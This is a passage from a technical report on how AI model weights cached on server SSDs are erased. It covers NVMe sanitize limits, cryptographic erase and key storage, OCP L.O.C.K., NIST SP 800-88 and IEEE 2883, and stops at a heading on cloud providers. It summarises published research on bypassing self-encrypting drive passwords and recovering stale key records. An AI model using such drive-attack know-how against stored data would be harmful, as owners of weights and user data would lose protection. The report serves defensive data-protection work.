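The feature has limits. Suhler explains that two reads of the same address may give different results, because manufacturers don't want repeated reads to reveal how reliable their flash is. The value that a block erase leaves also varies between manufacturers, so the operator has to know which value to expect. The feature can't show that a key change destroyed the old key. And because the firmware supplies all the data, a faulty or malicious drive could return convincing results for flash that it never erased.

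An audit after a sanitize can't check spare flash or retired blocks either. Geldman and Hatfield, from the drive makers Kioxia and Seagate, point out that it can cover only storage accessible through the interface.

### Has anyone tested current drives?

The most direct way to check an erase is still to remove the chips and read them, as Wei and colleagues did. According to an appendix to the NVM Express base specification, however, an examiner can't tell from the chips alone how the drive encoded the data, which parts hold firmware, or which blocks the drive had retired. The test also normally ruins the drive, so a provider can't use it on drives it wants to rent out again. The provider could instead test a few drives of each model and firmware version, then rely on the status log and read-back for the rest. The results from the tested drives apply to the others only if the provider uses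 the same erase command and settings on them.

None of the specifications, presentations and guides cited here reports a laboratory test from 2020 or later of whether current NVMe drives carry out these commands correctly. Such tests may exist, and manufacturers presumably run their own. The successful block erase in *NVMe Sanitize* is one user's experience with one drive, and it shows only what the drive reported and returned. These sources therefore don't show how often Format NVM and Sanitize fail on the drives in today's AI servers.

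An independent certification scheme would help, and Suhler reported in 2024 that the IEEE working group was exploring one. Suhler also warned that customers who don't trust sanitization may destroy drives they could have reused. *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard, January 2026) still listed what constitutes "proof" of sanitization among the field's open questions.

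## When does destroying the key count as erasing the weights?

Destroying the key erases the weights if the drive encrypted them before storing them and nobody has, or can recover, another copy of the key. Format NVM and Sanitize both offer this method, called cryptographic erase. It leaves the encrypted weights in the flash, including any stale copies and retired blocks that other methods might miss, but makes all of them unreadable at once. The key is only a few dozen bytes, but it is hard to destroy because keys are easy to copy and the drive may keep its key in the same kind of flash as the weights.

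### Keys that protect other keys

A self-encrypting drive encrypts data in an engine between the server and the flash, normally with a cipher called AES. In the strongest common setup, the media encryption key consists of two 32-byte AES keys, 64 bytes in total.

The drive has to keep this key while the power is off, or it could not read its data afterward. It can protect the stored key by encrypting it with another key, which is called wrapping. The wrapping key may come from a password, a secret in the drive's controller chip, or both. When a user changes the password, the drive wraps the same media key again without changing the data.

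If a media key is wrapped, the drive can erase it by destroying either all copies of it or all copies of a key that protected it, according to the Open Compute Project's specification for drive makers (OCP, 2025). The project is a group through which data-centre operators and their suppliers share hardware designs.

The second option works only if nobody can unwrap the media key without the destroyed key. If a drive computes its wrapping key from two secrets, A and B, destroying either one is enough. But if the drive stores one copy of the media key wrapped with A and another wrapped with B, so that either of two passwords opens it, B can still be used to unwrap the media key after A is destroyed.

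### What has to be true

Destroying the key erases the weights only if they were encrypted before they first reached the flash. Self-encrypting drives encrypt everything from the start, even if nobody sets a password, but software encryption begins only when someone turns it on. If a customer caches the weights for a week and then encrypts the disk, stale unencrypted copies may remain on the flash, and destroying the key won't erase them.

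The key must also be impractical to guess. A machine making a billion billion guesses per second would need about 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit key, and many drives use 256-bit keys. A long key can still be weak if the drive generated it badly. If only 40 of its bits were unpredictable, a machine making a billion guesses per second would find it within about 18 minutes.

Destroying the key counts as erasing the weights only if no other copy of the key exists. Key-management services often back up keys so that customers don't lose their data, and some organizations deposit keys with a third party (escrow). Keys can also leak by accident. OCP considers an attacker who takes debugging dumps or logs from a working drive and steals the drive later. If the dump contained the key, the attacker could still decrypt the data after the key was erased from the drive.

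Finally, the drive must be able to erase the place where it keeps the key, and flash makes this difficult.

### A key stored in flash

Suppose a drive keeps its key record in page 500 of the flash. For a cryptographic erase, the firmware generates a new key, writes a new record to page 812 and marks page 500 as invalid. The drive can no longer decrypt the old weights, and its status log shows a successful erase. But page 500 still holds the old record until garbage collection clears it. A laboratory that finds this page may be able to decrypt all the old weights that remain in the flash.

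Wrapping the media key helps only if the laboratory can't get the wrapping key. Cloud servers may well run their drives without a password, in which case the drive itself contains everything needed to unwrap the media key. The laboratory then has no password to guess, though it may still have to extract a secret from the controller chip or make the controller use it.

Drive makers can avoid stale records by always keeping the key at the same physical location and erasing that location before they report success. The faint traces that Buddhanoy found in erased cells are of limited use for recovering a key. If the errors fell at random, someone who read 80 percent of the bits of a 256-bit key correctly, Buddhanoy's best rate, would still have to search about 2¹⁸⁵ combinations to correct the rest, which is far too many. A 128-bit key would leave about 2⁹², which is also too many to search for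 now, but by a much smaller margin. An attacker who found traces of several copies of the key could compare them and remove many of the errors.

### Nine drives under examination

Researchers have found that some real drives leave old key records behind. In *Self-encrypting deception*, Meijer and van Gastel examined nine consumer drives from three manufacturers to see whether someone who held a locked, switched-off drive could read it without the password. They published their first results in November 2018. They obtained the firmware where they could, worked out how it handled passwords and keys, and tested their conclusions using debugging ports or modified firmware.

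| Drive | The researchers' verdict on a locked drive | What happens to old key records |
|---|---|---|
| Crucial MX100, MX200 and MX300 | Compromised | The drive keeps them in a separate flash chip without wear leveling |
| Sandisk X600 | Probably compromised | Old copies remain after a password change |
| Samsung 840 EVO | Depends on the settings | An old copy sometimes remains, usually for about a week |
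| Samsung 850 EVO | Depends on the settings | The drive uses a fixed location, according to Samsung |
| Samsung 950 PRO | Probably safe | Presumably the same as the 850 EVO |
| Samsung T3 and T5 | Compromised | Presumably the same as the 850 EVO |

The MX100's firmware compared the password with a stored value but didn't use the password to unwrap the media key. The researchers changed the comparison through a debugging port so that any password opened the drive. The MX300 tied its keys to passwords, but it also stored a copy of the wrapping key under a password of all zeros. The researchers had no firmware for the T5. They compared its encrypted key record before and after setting a password, then restored one 16-byte block to its earlier value, which unlocked the drive.

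These flaws matter a great deal to someone who relies on a password to protect a stolen drive, but they matter less for erasure. A locked drive must keep its media key so that the owner can unlock it later, and the attacks reached that key without the password. A proper cryptographic erase destroys the old key, so an attacker who then bypasses the password check can read only noise.

Old key records matter for erasure because they can survive an update. The 840 EVO stored its key record in wear-leveled flash, and about one update in 20 put the new record in a different place and left the old one intact. Meijer and van Gastel set a password, recovered the earlier record in which the key was unprotected, and used one of the manufacturer's diagnostic commands to make the drive use that record again. They demonstrated this for a new password, but a cryptographic erase that replaced the record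 in the same way could also leave the old key behind. In their measurements, about a week of casual office use overwrote the old record, so a drive unplugged immediately after the erase could still contain it.

The X600 shows that whether old key records survive can depend on details of the firmware. The drive wrote its key record to a new location at every update, and old versions usually stayed in the flash after a password change. But when the drive removed one particular unprotected key, it also erased all earlier versions of the record, and Meijer and van Gastel confirmed that none survived.

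They looked for other problems that could undermine an erase:

- A drive may generate predictable keys. In the models for which they describe key generation, the drives used hardware random number generators, and the researchers found no weakness.
- A drive may copy its memory, keys included, into flash before going to sleep. They tested the 850 EVO by leaving marker values in its memory, putting it to sleep and cutting the power. The markers disappeared, so the drive had not saved them.
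- A drive may use one media key for several separately locked areas. It then can't cryptographically erase one area without losing the others, which would rule out wiping a single tenant's share of a drive.

The manufacturers confirmed the flaws and prepared firmware updates for the models they still supported. The findings for these nine drives don't carry over to the data-centre drives in AI servers, which are newer and have different firmware. Only one of the nine used NVMe, and it did comparatively well. Passing a standard compliance test still isn't enough reason to trust a drive's encryption, because these tests check how the drive responds to commands and don't reveal where it stores its keys.

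Buyers of current drives can at least read the certification documents. SanDisk's *Ultrastar® DC SN650 BiCS5 NVMe® TCG Opal SSD* (2026) is a security policy for a data-centre drive under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. The standard requires such policies to cover where a module stores its keys and how it destroys them. DigiStor (2026) published a comparable document for its enterprise drives under Common Criteria, an international evaluation scheme.

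### Three places for the key

The media key can be kept outside the drive. A provider can encrypt data in separate hardware, such as a card between the server's processor and its drives, and keep the key there. AWS protects its local disks in roughly this way. Alternatively, the server's own software can encrypt the data and hold the key only in memory.

| Where the key is | What destroys it | Whom or what the owner must trust | What a thief gets from a drive taken before the erase |
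|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a self-encrypting drive | A Sanitize or Format command | The drive's firmware and whoever sends the command | All the weights, if nobody had set a password |
| In separate provider hardware | The provider's control system | The provider's hardware, software and staff | Encrypted data |
| In the server's memory only | Closing the encrypted disk or cutting the power | The operating system and anyone who can read the server's memory | Encrypted data |

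A self-encrypting drive with no password decrypts its contents for anyone who plugs it in. Its encryption therefore protects the weights only after someone successfully changes the key. A technician who removes the drive before then can read the whole cache on another computer.

Encrypting the data on separate hardware avoids this problem, because the drive receives only encrypted data and never has the key. Stale pages, retired blocks and false success reports from the drive then matter much less. The owner of the weights has to trust the provider instead, because an insider who can export the key, or make the hardware decrypt the drive for someone else, can still get the weights.

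A customer can destroy the key without the drive maker's help by using encryption software that picks a random key at start-up and keeps it only in memory. Meijer and van Gastel preferred software encryption because outsiders can inspect it more easily than a drive's firmware. But while the server runs, someone with physical access may be able to read the key out of memory, and on a virtual machine the provider's hypervisor can usually do so too. The operating system might also save the key to disk in a crash dump. Every reboot loses the key, so the cache becomes unreadable and the server must download the model again.

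Key Per I/O is a specification from the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry body that writes standards for self-encrypting drives. It combines some of these features, since the drive does the encrypting but the server supplies the keys. Each read or write carries a tag that identifies the key to use. A provider could use a separate key for each tenant or each model and erase one tenant's data by destroying one key, even if that data shares flash blocks with other tenants' data.

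Anyone who relies on this has to trust the drive to erase the key and the server or key-management service not to keep a copy. The drive can't verify that no copy was kept. OCP's L.O.C.K. specification addresses this by having the drive mix each incoming key with a secret of its own before using it. Destroying that secret makes the data unreadable even if someone has kept the original key. The mixing conflicts with a current Common Criteria rule on incoming keys, so a drive that must satisfy the rule may have to do without Key Per I/O.

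### How OCP L.O.C.K. works

Microsoft, Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm developed L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key management), according to the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). Version 1.0 appeared in September 2025. The large cloud companies wanted it because they didn't trust drives to erase their own keys and were shredding drives by default. Huffman and Prewitt (2024), of Google and Microsoft, complained that drives' security features varied in quality, were tedious to audit and were extremely hard to fix once in use.

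The design moves the handling of the media keys from the drive's firmware to Caliptra, an open-source security block that chip makers can build into their chips. Caliptra generates or computes the media key and passes it directly to the encryption engine. The firmware can send Caliptra a request to load or unload a key but can't read the key itself. The engine discards all its keys whenever the drive loses power.

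To load a media key again, Caliptra has to recompute the secret that protects it. Here *f* stands for a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse:

epoch key = *f*(soft epoch key, hard epoch key)

protecting secret = *f*(epoch key, data protection key, any additional parties' keys)

The soft epoch key is a random number that the firmware stores in flash. Caliptra derives the hard epoch key from a secret unique to the chip and a random seed stored in the chip's fuses, tiny components that can each be changed only once. The data protection key belongs to the user of the data and may depend on a password. Every media key on the drive depends on the epoch key, so destroying either the soft or the hard epoch key makes all the data unreadable.

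The optional keys allow other parties to block access. Each party supplies its own access key, which the drive never stores permanently. The party can encrypt the key before sending it so that the server can't read it. In principle, the owner of the weights could be one of these parties. After the rental ended and the drive restarted, the provider could not decrypt the cache unless the owner sent its key.

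A full erase, which OCP calls a hard cryptographic erase, goes as follows:

1. The firmware destroys the soft epoch key.
2. The firmware blows every fuse that holds the current seed, so that all 256 bits end up with the same value.
3. The drive restarts. Caliptra finds no valid seed and refuses to load any media key.
4. The provider sends the drive a random number. The drive returns a signed statement that contains this number, the state of both epoch keys and the number of hard erases left.
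5. The firmware writes a new seed into unused fuses and creates a new soft epoch key, and the drive is ready for its next user.

The random number in step 4 prevents someone from replaying an old statement. Halvorsen, Lundin and Andersen (2025) explain in *OCP LOCK Integration* that the statement is good evidence because a drive can't hold readable user data without working epoch keys. Proof that the keys are gone therefore also proves that the data is gone, which reading back an encrypted drive can't do.

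A drive can perform only a limited number of hard erases, because its fuses hold between four and 16 seeds and each seed works once. A provider that performed a hard erase every month would run out within 16 months. The provider can then permanently switch the drive to a mode in which it keeps working but can perform only soft erases. It would make sense to use soft erases between tenants and save hard erases for drives that leave the data centre.

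A soft erase destroys only the soft epoch key, which is stored in flash, and wear leveling could leave a stale copy there, as it did with old key records on the 840 EVO. The signed statement is also weaker, because Caliptra checks the fuses itself but relies on the firmware for the state of the soft epoch key. A later tenant probably couldn't exploit either weakness. But a laboratory that found the old soft key and ran its own firmware on the drive might be able to load the key back into Caliptra, which would still have a valid seed unless the fuses had been blown.

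The threat model goes as far as governments. OCP assumes an attacker who can:

- intercept a drive during delivery or steal it from a data centre;
- take its chips apart;
- run any firmware on it, even with the manufacturer's stolen signing keys;
- disturb the processor to make it skip instructions;
- read all the design documents.

The model also covers a faulty server that fails to carry out an erase properly. But L.O.C.K. protects data on a drive at rest, so it doesn't stop an administrator from copying the weights while the drive is running normally. The firmware must still supply properly random soft keys, control who may order an erase, and wipe the right things in the right order. OCP expects manufacturers to submit this work to an outside security review.

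### Can anyone buy such a drive?

Drives probably don't use Caliptra L.O.C.K. yet. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-hardware group that maintains Caliptra, released version 2.1 with L.O.C.K. in October 2025. That release was a hardware design, which chip makers still had to build into drive controllers. The OCP specification and its later draft both carry a notice that nobody had yet written the Caliptra firmware for L.O.C.K.

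The commands a server would use to order an erase came later. In April 2025, the Trusted Computing Group (2025) began work on a standard for erasing keys held in fuses. Its *TCG Storage Feature Set: Epoch Key Purge* (2026), published on August 7, 2026, is probably the same project under a new name. CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed a talk by two Samsung engineers for October 15, 2026, on making L.O.C.K. comply with FIPS requirements. According to the talk's summary, that work is still under way.

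Announcements of new drives also suggest that L.O.C.K. is not yet in use. Kioxia helped write the specification, but StorageReview's *KIOXIA CM10 Is Its First PCIe 6.0 Enterprise SSD* doesn't list L.O.C.K. among the security options of the CM10, which select customers were testing in mid-2026. StorageNewsletter's *FMS 2026* (2026) describes a new ScaleFlux SSD controller with Caliptra 2.0, the version before L.O.C.K., with the first samples expected in the last quarter of 2026. Google and Microsoft have committed to using L.O.C.K. in their storage products, so drives that support it should come, but the drives that hold weight caches today almost certainly rely on their own firmware to destroy keys.

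### How much data one key may cover

Most self-encrypting drives use AES in a mode called XTS, which makes the result depend on the data's address as well as its contents. Two identical pieces of a model therefore look different if the drive stores them in different places. The protection weakens very slightly as one key covers more data, so the 2025 edition of the standard for XTS, IEEE 1619, sets a limit. One key may cover at most 2⁴⁴ blocks of 16 bytes each:

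2⁴⁴ × 16 bytes = 2⁴⁸ bytes = 256 tebibytes (TiB), or about 281 TB

The standard recommends a much lower limit of 1 TiB (about 1.1 TB) per key. The largest Kioxia CM10 holds 61.44 TB, so it could meet the requirement with one key but would need 56 to follow the recommendation. A 3.84 TB drive would need four.

The limit guards against a coincidence. If two blocks happen to give AES the same input after XTS has mixed in their addresses, someone who noticed could learn how the two blocks relate to each other. For *n* blocks, the chance of at least one such coincidence is roughly:

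*n*² ÷ 2¹²⁹

The chance of this is about one in two trillion at 256 TiB and about one in 46 trillion for a full 61.44 TB drive. Even if it happened, the attacker would learn something about 32 bytes and nothing about the key. Exceeding the recommendation therefore doesn't put a leftover model at any practical risk.

The number of keys matters more for erasure. A drive with 56 media keys has to destroy all of them, or one key that they all depend on. If the firmware misses one media key, about a terabyte could stay readable, enough to hold most of Kimi K3's weights. Under L.O.C.K., the epoch keys cover every media key on the drive, but OCP leaves the drive's firmware to enforce the data limit.

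### If someone breaks the cipher later

Cryptographic erase leaves the encrypted weights in the flash until new data replaces them, and someone who copies the flash contents before then can keep them indefinitely. The weights would become readable if anyone found a serious flaw in AES, but no such flaw is publicly known.

Quantum computers would weaken AES but not break it. Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum method, would reduce the search for a 256-bit key to about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is still far out of reach. A 128-bit key would take about 2⁶⁴ steps, which leaves a much smaller safety margin, although a quantum computer would have to perform the steps largely one after another. TCG's widely used Opal standard allows both key lengths, so the owner of weights that must stay secret for decades should ask for 256 bits.

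Public-key methods such as RSA are much more vulnerable to quantum computers. Drives don't use them to encrypt stored data, but servers may use them to deliver keys. An attacker could record the delivery of a Key Per I/O key, keep a copy of the drive's flash, and decrypt the data years later by breaking the public-key method. This wouldn't work if the drive had mixed in a secret of its own and since destroyed it. L.O.C.K. does this, and it also supports ML-KEM, a newer method for delivering access keys that is meant to resist quantum computers.

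US agencies have been urging organizations to move to quantum-resistant methods. This mainly means replacing public-key methods, while AES stays in use.

A provider can reduce the risk by changing the key and then running a block erase. The block erase takes minutes and removes most or all of the encrypted data, so little would be left for anyone who later learned to break the encryption. A later leak may also do less harm, because a model that is valuable today may be worth little once better ones are freely available. This is less true of a model trained on private records, which may remain sensitive long after the model is out of date.

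## What do NIST SP 800-88 and related standards require when a node changes hands?

Under NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88), an organization that reuses a drive internally should normally make the old data unrecoverable even in a laboratory. If the drive held highly sensitive data and is leaving the organization, the organization should destroy it. US federal agencies must sanitize their media, but most private companies can choose whether to follow the guidelines. The guidelines are hard to apply to rented nodes, because a drive can leave the customer's control while staying under the provider's.

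### Clear, purge and destroy

The current edition is Revision 2, which Chandramouli and Hibbard wrote and NIST published on September 26, 2025. It keeps the three sanitization methods of earlier editions. In their draft of July 2025, Chandramouli and Hibbard define each one by the attack it should withstand and by what happens to the drive:

- Clear protects every address that the user can reach against simple recovery through the drive's normal interface. The usual technique is an overwrite.
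- Purge makes recovery infeasible "using state-of-the-art laboratory techniques" and leaves the drive potentially reusable. The techniques for an SSD are overwriting, block erase and cryptographic erase, all through dedicated sanitize commands.
- Destroy meets the same laboratory standard and also ends the drive's use for storage.

The draft assumes that a hostile government could have such a laboratory. The table applies the draft's methods to a node's SSD, assuming each works as intended.

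| Method | What a later tenant can read | What a laboratory can recover | What remains of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Nothing | Possibly old data from spare flash and retired blocks | Some stale copies |
| Purge by block erase | Nothing | Nothing usable | Faint traces at most |
| Purge by cryptographic erase | Nothing usable | Encrypted data only | Potentially all of them, encrypted |
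| Destroy | There is no working drive | Nothing usable | Fragments or ash |

Merely deleting a weight cache doesn't count as clearing it, because the contents may still be readable.

Jetico's *NIST SP 800-88 Guidelines for Media Sanitization Explained* (2021), a guide the erasure-software company updated in September 2026, lists the NVMe command Format with User Data Erase as a clear technique and the NVMe command Sanitize as a purge technique. A provider that uses that Format setting may therefore be able to claim only clear, the weaker method, even if the drive erases everything.

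Some methods of destruction are also weaker than others. In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding or pulverizing media unless they hold only the least sensitive data, because storage keeps getting denser and its materials harder. The remaining methods are burning, melting and disintegration, and Jetico gives a particle size of about 2 mm for disintegration. A flash chip might measure 10 mm by 10 mm, so a shredder that leaves larger pieces could leave a chip intact. The large cloud companies shred drives by default, which doesn't necessarily meet NIST's advice for valuable weights.

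### What changed from 2014

The previous edition, from 2014, gave instructions for specific kinds of device. Chabinsky (2018), in *Clear, Purge & Destroy*, counts nine categories, from paper and office equipment to flash memory. Revision 2 drops these instructions. For technical detail, Chandramouli and Hibbard refer readers to IEEE 2883, specifications from the US National Security Agency (NSA), or another standard the organization has approved.

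NIST SP 800-88 mainly covers how an organization runs its sanitization program. The organization should decide in advance which method suits which data, who carries it out, who approves the result and what records to keep. A customer therefore learns little about a particular drive from a provider's statement that it "follows NIST 800-88". The customer also needs to know which method, technique and technical standard the provider used on that drive.

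Revision 2 recommends less checking of the drive's contents than the 2014 edition did. According to Chabinsky, the 2014 edition recommended verifying the result on a representative sample. BitRaser, another seller of erasure software, reports that the final text of Revision 2 no longer calls for elaborate sampling unless the organization requires it. So a provider can follow the guidelines without reading back any addresses, as long as it checks for errors and decides whether the result is good enough.

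The organization should still complete a certificate for each sanitized drive, although the draft lets it skip this for large numbers of drives holding very low-sensitivity data. The certificate records the drive's serial number, the sanitization method, technique and tool, and the person who checked the result. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that certificates alone show only that particular drives were sanitized. To notice a missing drive, a company must also record when each drive arrives and when it leaves its server.

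The new edition also brings cloud storage into scope by replacing the term "electronic media" with "information storage media", according to Connolly. Connolly quotes the final text as preferring purge to clear "when possible".

The final version covers cryptographic erase at greater length. It accepts more types of keys, explains how to destroy them and clarifies when an organization may rely on keys managed outside the drive, according to NIST's summary of the work by Chandramouli and Hibbard. BitRaser reports that the final version calls for at least 128 bits of security. Connolly adds that it urges caution with data that will stay sensitive for a long time, since quantum computers or other advances might weaken the encryption.

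The draft lists ten points that a buyer should settle with a drive maker before relying on cryptographic erase. One is what happens to the earlier copy of a media key when a user sets a password, which is where Meijer and van Gastel found a weakness in the Samsung 840 EVO. Another is how the drive handles defects in the place where it stores its key. In the draft's sample answer, a fictional drive tries to rewrite the defective location, then continues and reports success if everything else worked. A buyer could reasonably reject that answer because the old key might still be in the defective location.

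### The IEEE standards

IEEE 2883 contains the technical requirements that NIST has dropped. IEEE (2022) describes it as covering both physical and logical storage, with requirements for each technology. It uses the same three methods as NIST but calls the last one "destruct". Chandramouli and colleagues note that NVM Express and the Open Compute Project, whose specifications drive makers follow, both refer to IEEE 2883 for what counts as a purge.

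IEEE (2025) released a companion document, IEEE 2883.1, in June 2025 to help organizations choose a sanitization method. According to BitRaser, it treats risk as a combination of the likely loss and the chance that an adversary gets the data, either by reaching the drive before the wipe or by recovering something afterward. A stronger wipe reduces only the chance of recovery afterward. A company that purges every drive still runs a considerable risk if it leaves failed ones in an unlocked cupboard for a month before purging them.

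The document also recommends sanitizing storage before its first use. This can remove malicious software and replace any encryption keys that came with the drive. A company that rents or buys second-hand servers has good reason to do the same, since it can't know who held the old keys.

The existing standards are weakest on shared cloud storage. SNIA notes that the first edition of IEEE 2883 focuses on physical media. IEEE's P2883.2 project is meant to fill this gap. IEEE describes it as recommendations for builders of virtualized and cloud storage, including systems with several tenants, self-encrypting drives, and data that the server encrypts. Chandramouli and colleagues still listed it as under development in January 2026.

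They also listed P3406, a project that will set requirements for purge and destruct, and a new version of IEEE 2883 that will refer to it. Their open questions included how clear and purge differ and whether purge should still require resistance to advanced laboratory techniques. The answers could change what counts as a purged drive, so a contract should name the edition of the standard as well as its number.

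### How sensitive are model weights?

NIST bases the choice of sanitization method on the sensitivity of the data rather than the type of drive. Federal agencies use FIPS 199 to categorize data as low, moderate or high according to the harm that disclosure would cause. The draft of SP 800-88 doesn't mention AI models, so the owner has to decide which category weights belong in.

One sentence in the draft exempts unclassified media from sanitization if they were never part of a classified system and contain no personal data or government information marked for official use only. Read alone, it could mislead an owner into thinking that a drive full of a company's secret weights is exempt. But elsewhere the draft allows an organization to skip sanitization only if disclosure would cause no financial loss, damage to its assets or harm to its mission. This second test makes much more sense for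 a company whose main asset is a model.

An unmodified copy of Kimi K3 could pass the test, much like the draft's example of harmless data, a mass-produced program on an unopened DVD. But the drive may also hold customers' prompts or a version of the model trained on private records. BitRaser's summary of IEEE 2883.1 recommends choosing a method based on the most sensitive data on the drive, and it lists intellectual property among the things whose exposure can cause a high loss. The weights of a valuable closed model would therefore usually belong in the high category.

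Owners can also choose a sanitization method based on the attackers they expect. In 2024 RAND, a US research organization, did this for the security of model weights in general, using levels that range from amateurs to the most capable states. A company that plans for attacks by states should assume that the attacker has a laboratory, which rules out the clear method.

### Choosing a method

NIST's decision flow starts with whether anyone will reuse the drive, then covers how sensitive the data is and whether the drive will leave the organization's control. After sanitizing the drive, the organization validates and records the result. If it rejects the result, it tries again with another technique or a stronger method.

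The table compares Connolly's account of the outcomes of NIST's flow with BitRaser's account of the recommendations in IEEE 2883.1. Both companies sell erasure software, so they stand to gain when drives are purged rather than shredded.

| Situation | NIST Revision 2 | IEEE 2883.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The drive stays, with data of low sensitivity | Purge if possible, otherwise clear | Clear |
| The drive stays, with highly sensitive data | Purge | Purge |
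| The drive leaves, with data of low sensitivity | Purge may be enough | Clear may be enough |
| The drive leaves, with highly sensitive data | Destroy | Purge in most cases |
| The drive no longer works | Destroy | Destroy |

The standards disagree mainly about working drives that have held highly sensitive data and are leaving the owner's control. IEEE 2883.1 favours reuse because it reduces waste and the need to manufacture new drives, and it reserves destruction for broken or obsolete drives and for owners who will accept almost no risk. NIST's flow gives more weight to the possibility that a purge has failed. For a closed model worth far more than a new SSD, destroying the drive, as NIST's flow directs, seems safer unless the owner has good evidence that the purge works on that model of drive.

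### Three handovers

Suppose a company moves a node from the team developing an unreleased model to the team that runs customer support. The drive stays under the company's control, so the flow leads to purge. A purge protects the old weights even if the drive fails or leaves the company later, when nobody remembers what it once held. A clear would protect them only from people with ordinary access to the drive, such as the support team. A purge is also usually quicker than an overwrite.

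The company can't skip the wipe just because both teams handle equally sensitive data. NIST SP 800-88 advises organizations to consider internal boundaries when deciding whether a drive needs sanitizing. It gives the example of engineers and sales staff, who have no need to see each other's information even though it belongs in the same category.

When a lease on a server ends, the drive leaves the company's control, so NIST's guidance for a closed model is to destroy the drive. But the company doesn't own the drive and normally can't destroy it without the leasing firm's agreement. It could negotiate the right to keep or buy the drives before it signs the lease. The draft likewise advises organizations to decide early in a system's life how they will sanitize it.

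If the leasing firm insists on getting working drives back, the company can purge them and formally accept the remaining risk, or never cache the weights on them. The company also needs to find every part of the server that stores data, including any separate boot drive. A supplier can provide a statement of volatility, which lists the components that hold data and whether each keeps it without power.

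In the last case, a drive fails and the company wants to send it to the manufacturer. Under the draft, a drive that goes away for maintenance remains under organizational control if the contract specifically protects the confidentiality of its data. A drive that the company exchanges under warranty and won't get back is outside organizational control.

If the failed drive no longer responds to commands, the company can't purge it. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that destroying the drive may then be the only option. The company would probably have to give up the exchange unless the manufacturer accepts proof of destruction. However, if the server encrypted the drive's data with a key kept elsewhere, the company can still destroy the key.

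### When a cloud provider holds the drive

Chandramouli and Hibbard wrote in the draft that cryptographic erase "may be the only viable option" for purging cloud storage, because the customer normally can't reach the physical drive. They advise customers to understand their options before storing sensitive data. BitRaser's summary of the final text is firmer, calling cryptographic erase the only viable method for virtual storage.

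The customer can carry out this purge only if it controls the key; otherwise it depends on the provider. A customer can avoid this dependence by encrypting the weights with software inside the rented machine, but according to the draft, such software typically stores its keys in the file system or elsewhere on the drive. The draft therefore recommends combining cryptographic erase with another sanitization method unless the organization is confident that it has protected the keys and can destroy every copy.

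This advice is difficult for the customer because the other purge methods need access to the physical drive. Overwriting the files may miss stale copies, including any copies of the key. Keeping the key only in memory avoids much of the problem.

If a drive holds several customers' data and one of them leaves, the provider may sanitize only that customer's part, which NIST calls partial sanitization. Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer sanitizing the whole drive where possible, because data may have spilled outside the intended area, for instance when the drive replaced a bad block. Giving each customer a separate encryption key can help here.

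The draft accepts that a data centre may still choose partial sanitization, for three reasons: the drive stays in the provider's possession, customers can use only interface commands, and the provider trusts the mechanism. These are good reasons to think the next tenant won't get the weights, but they give little assurance that the provider's own staff, or a laboratory that obtains the drive later, couldn't recover them.

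The provider and the customer can also classify the same handover differently. When a node passes from one tenant to another, the provider can treat the drive as staying under its control and choose a method for internal reuse. The customer, who owns the weights, has lost control of the drive and can treat the data as having gone to another organization. NIST's flow would then lead to destroying the drive if the model is highly sensitive, but providers are unlikely to destroy their SSDs after every rental. The customer can't order destruction either, because NIST's destroy method doesn't apply to virtual storage. In practice, the customer has to accept the provider's purge, hold the encryption key itself or keep the weights off the drive.

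### Who has to follow these rules

SP 800-88 is voluntary for organizations outside the US government. Federal agencies must run a media sanitization program under FIPS 200, which sets their minimum security requirements. They choose detailed controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue. Cloud providers that sell to agencies take on many of the same controls through FedRAMP, the government's approval program for cloud services.

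MP-6, the control for sanitization, applies to low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, according to myctrl.tools' *MP-6 Media Sanitization*. An organization must sanitize media before disposing of them, releasing them from its control or releasing them for reuse, and the strength of the method must suit the sensitivity of the data. The organization specifies which media the control covers and which techniques it will use.

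Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's version, *MP-6 Media Sanitization*, fills in those blanks with data wiping and overwriting. That can be adequate for magnetic disks, but an ordinary overwrite of an SSD is only a clear, so an organization can have a written policy under MP-6 and still leave old data in the flash.

Another control, SC-4, requires the organization to prevent unauthorized transfers of information through shared resources, so a later tenant shouldn't be able to read an earlier tenant's files. But SC-4 doesn't cover the physical remains of deleted data, so a provider could satisfy it by making the drive return zeros. The owner of the weights also needs MP-6 to protect against data recovery in a laboratory.

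Classified information falls under stricter rules. NIST's guidelines don't apply to national security systems unless the responsible officials approve, and TAMU-CC notes that NSA standards control the sanitization of media that hold classified information. NSA's manual requires physical destruction of solid-state drives. This rule presumably covers a model trained on classified records, but it doesn't cover a company's secret weights just because they are valuable.

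| Rule | Who must follow it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS 200 and SP 800-53 | US federal agencies, and others by contract | Sanitize media before disposal, release or reuse |
| SP 800-88 | Mainly US federal agencies; voluntary for companies | Choose a method to suit the data, then validate and record the result |
| NSA standards | Organizations that hold classified US information | Destroy solid-state drives |
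| IEEE 2883 and 2883.1 | Whoever accepts them in a contract or policy | Use the technical methods in 2883; 2883.1 only gives recommendations |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Companies that want certification | Control how media are handled and disposed of |

ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, can make a voluntary practice harder to ignore, because a company that wants a certificate has to satisfy an auditor. Chandramouli and colleagues say that auditors now check storage explicitly and that certificates based on the 2013 edition, which predates the current storage provisions, are no longer valid after December 2025. But certification doesn't prove that any particular drive was purged.

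A private model owner can usually make these standards binding most directly through the contract. A clause that promises only "NIST-compliant deletion" could let the provider clear drives instead of purging them. A more useful clause would require the provider to purge each drive under a named edition of IEEE 2883 before a new tenant uses it, and to destroy any drive that fails before it can be purged.

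## What do cloud providers do to local disks between customers?

Most large providers encrypt the drives inside their servers and make old data unreadable by destroying the key, but they do this at different times. AWS destroys the key when a customer stops or terminates an instance, and Azure does so when the customer deletes the virtual machine. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in GPU servers, loses the key whenever a node reboots. Oracle promises a secure erase without naming the method, and Google encrypts everything but doesn't explain what happens to the key. Whether cached model weights survive a reboot therefore depends on the provider.

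### Five providers compared

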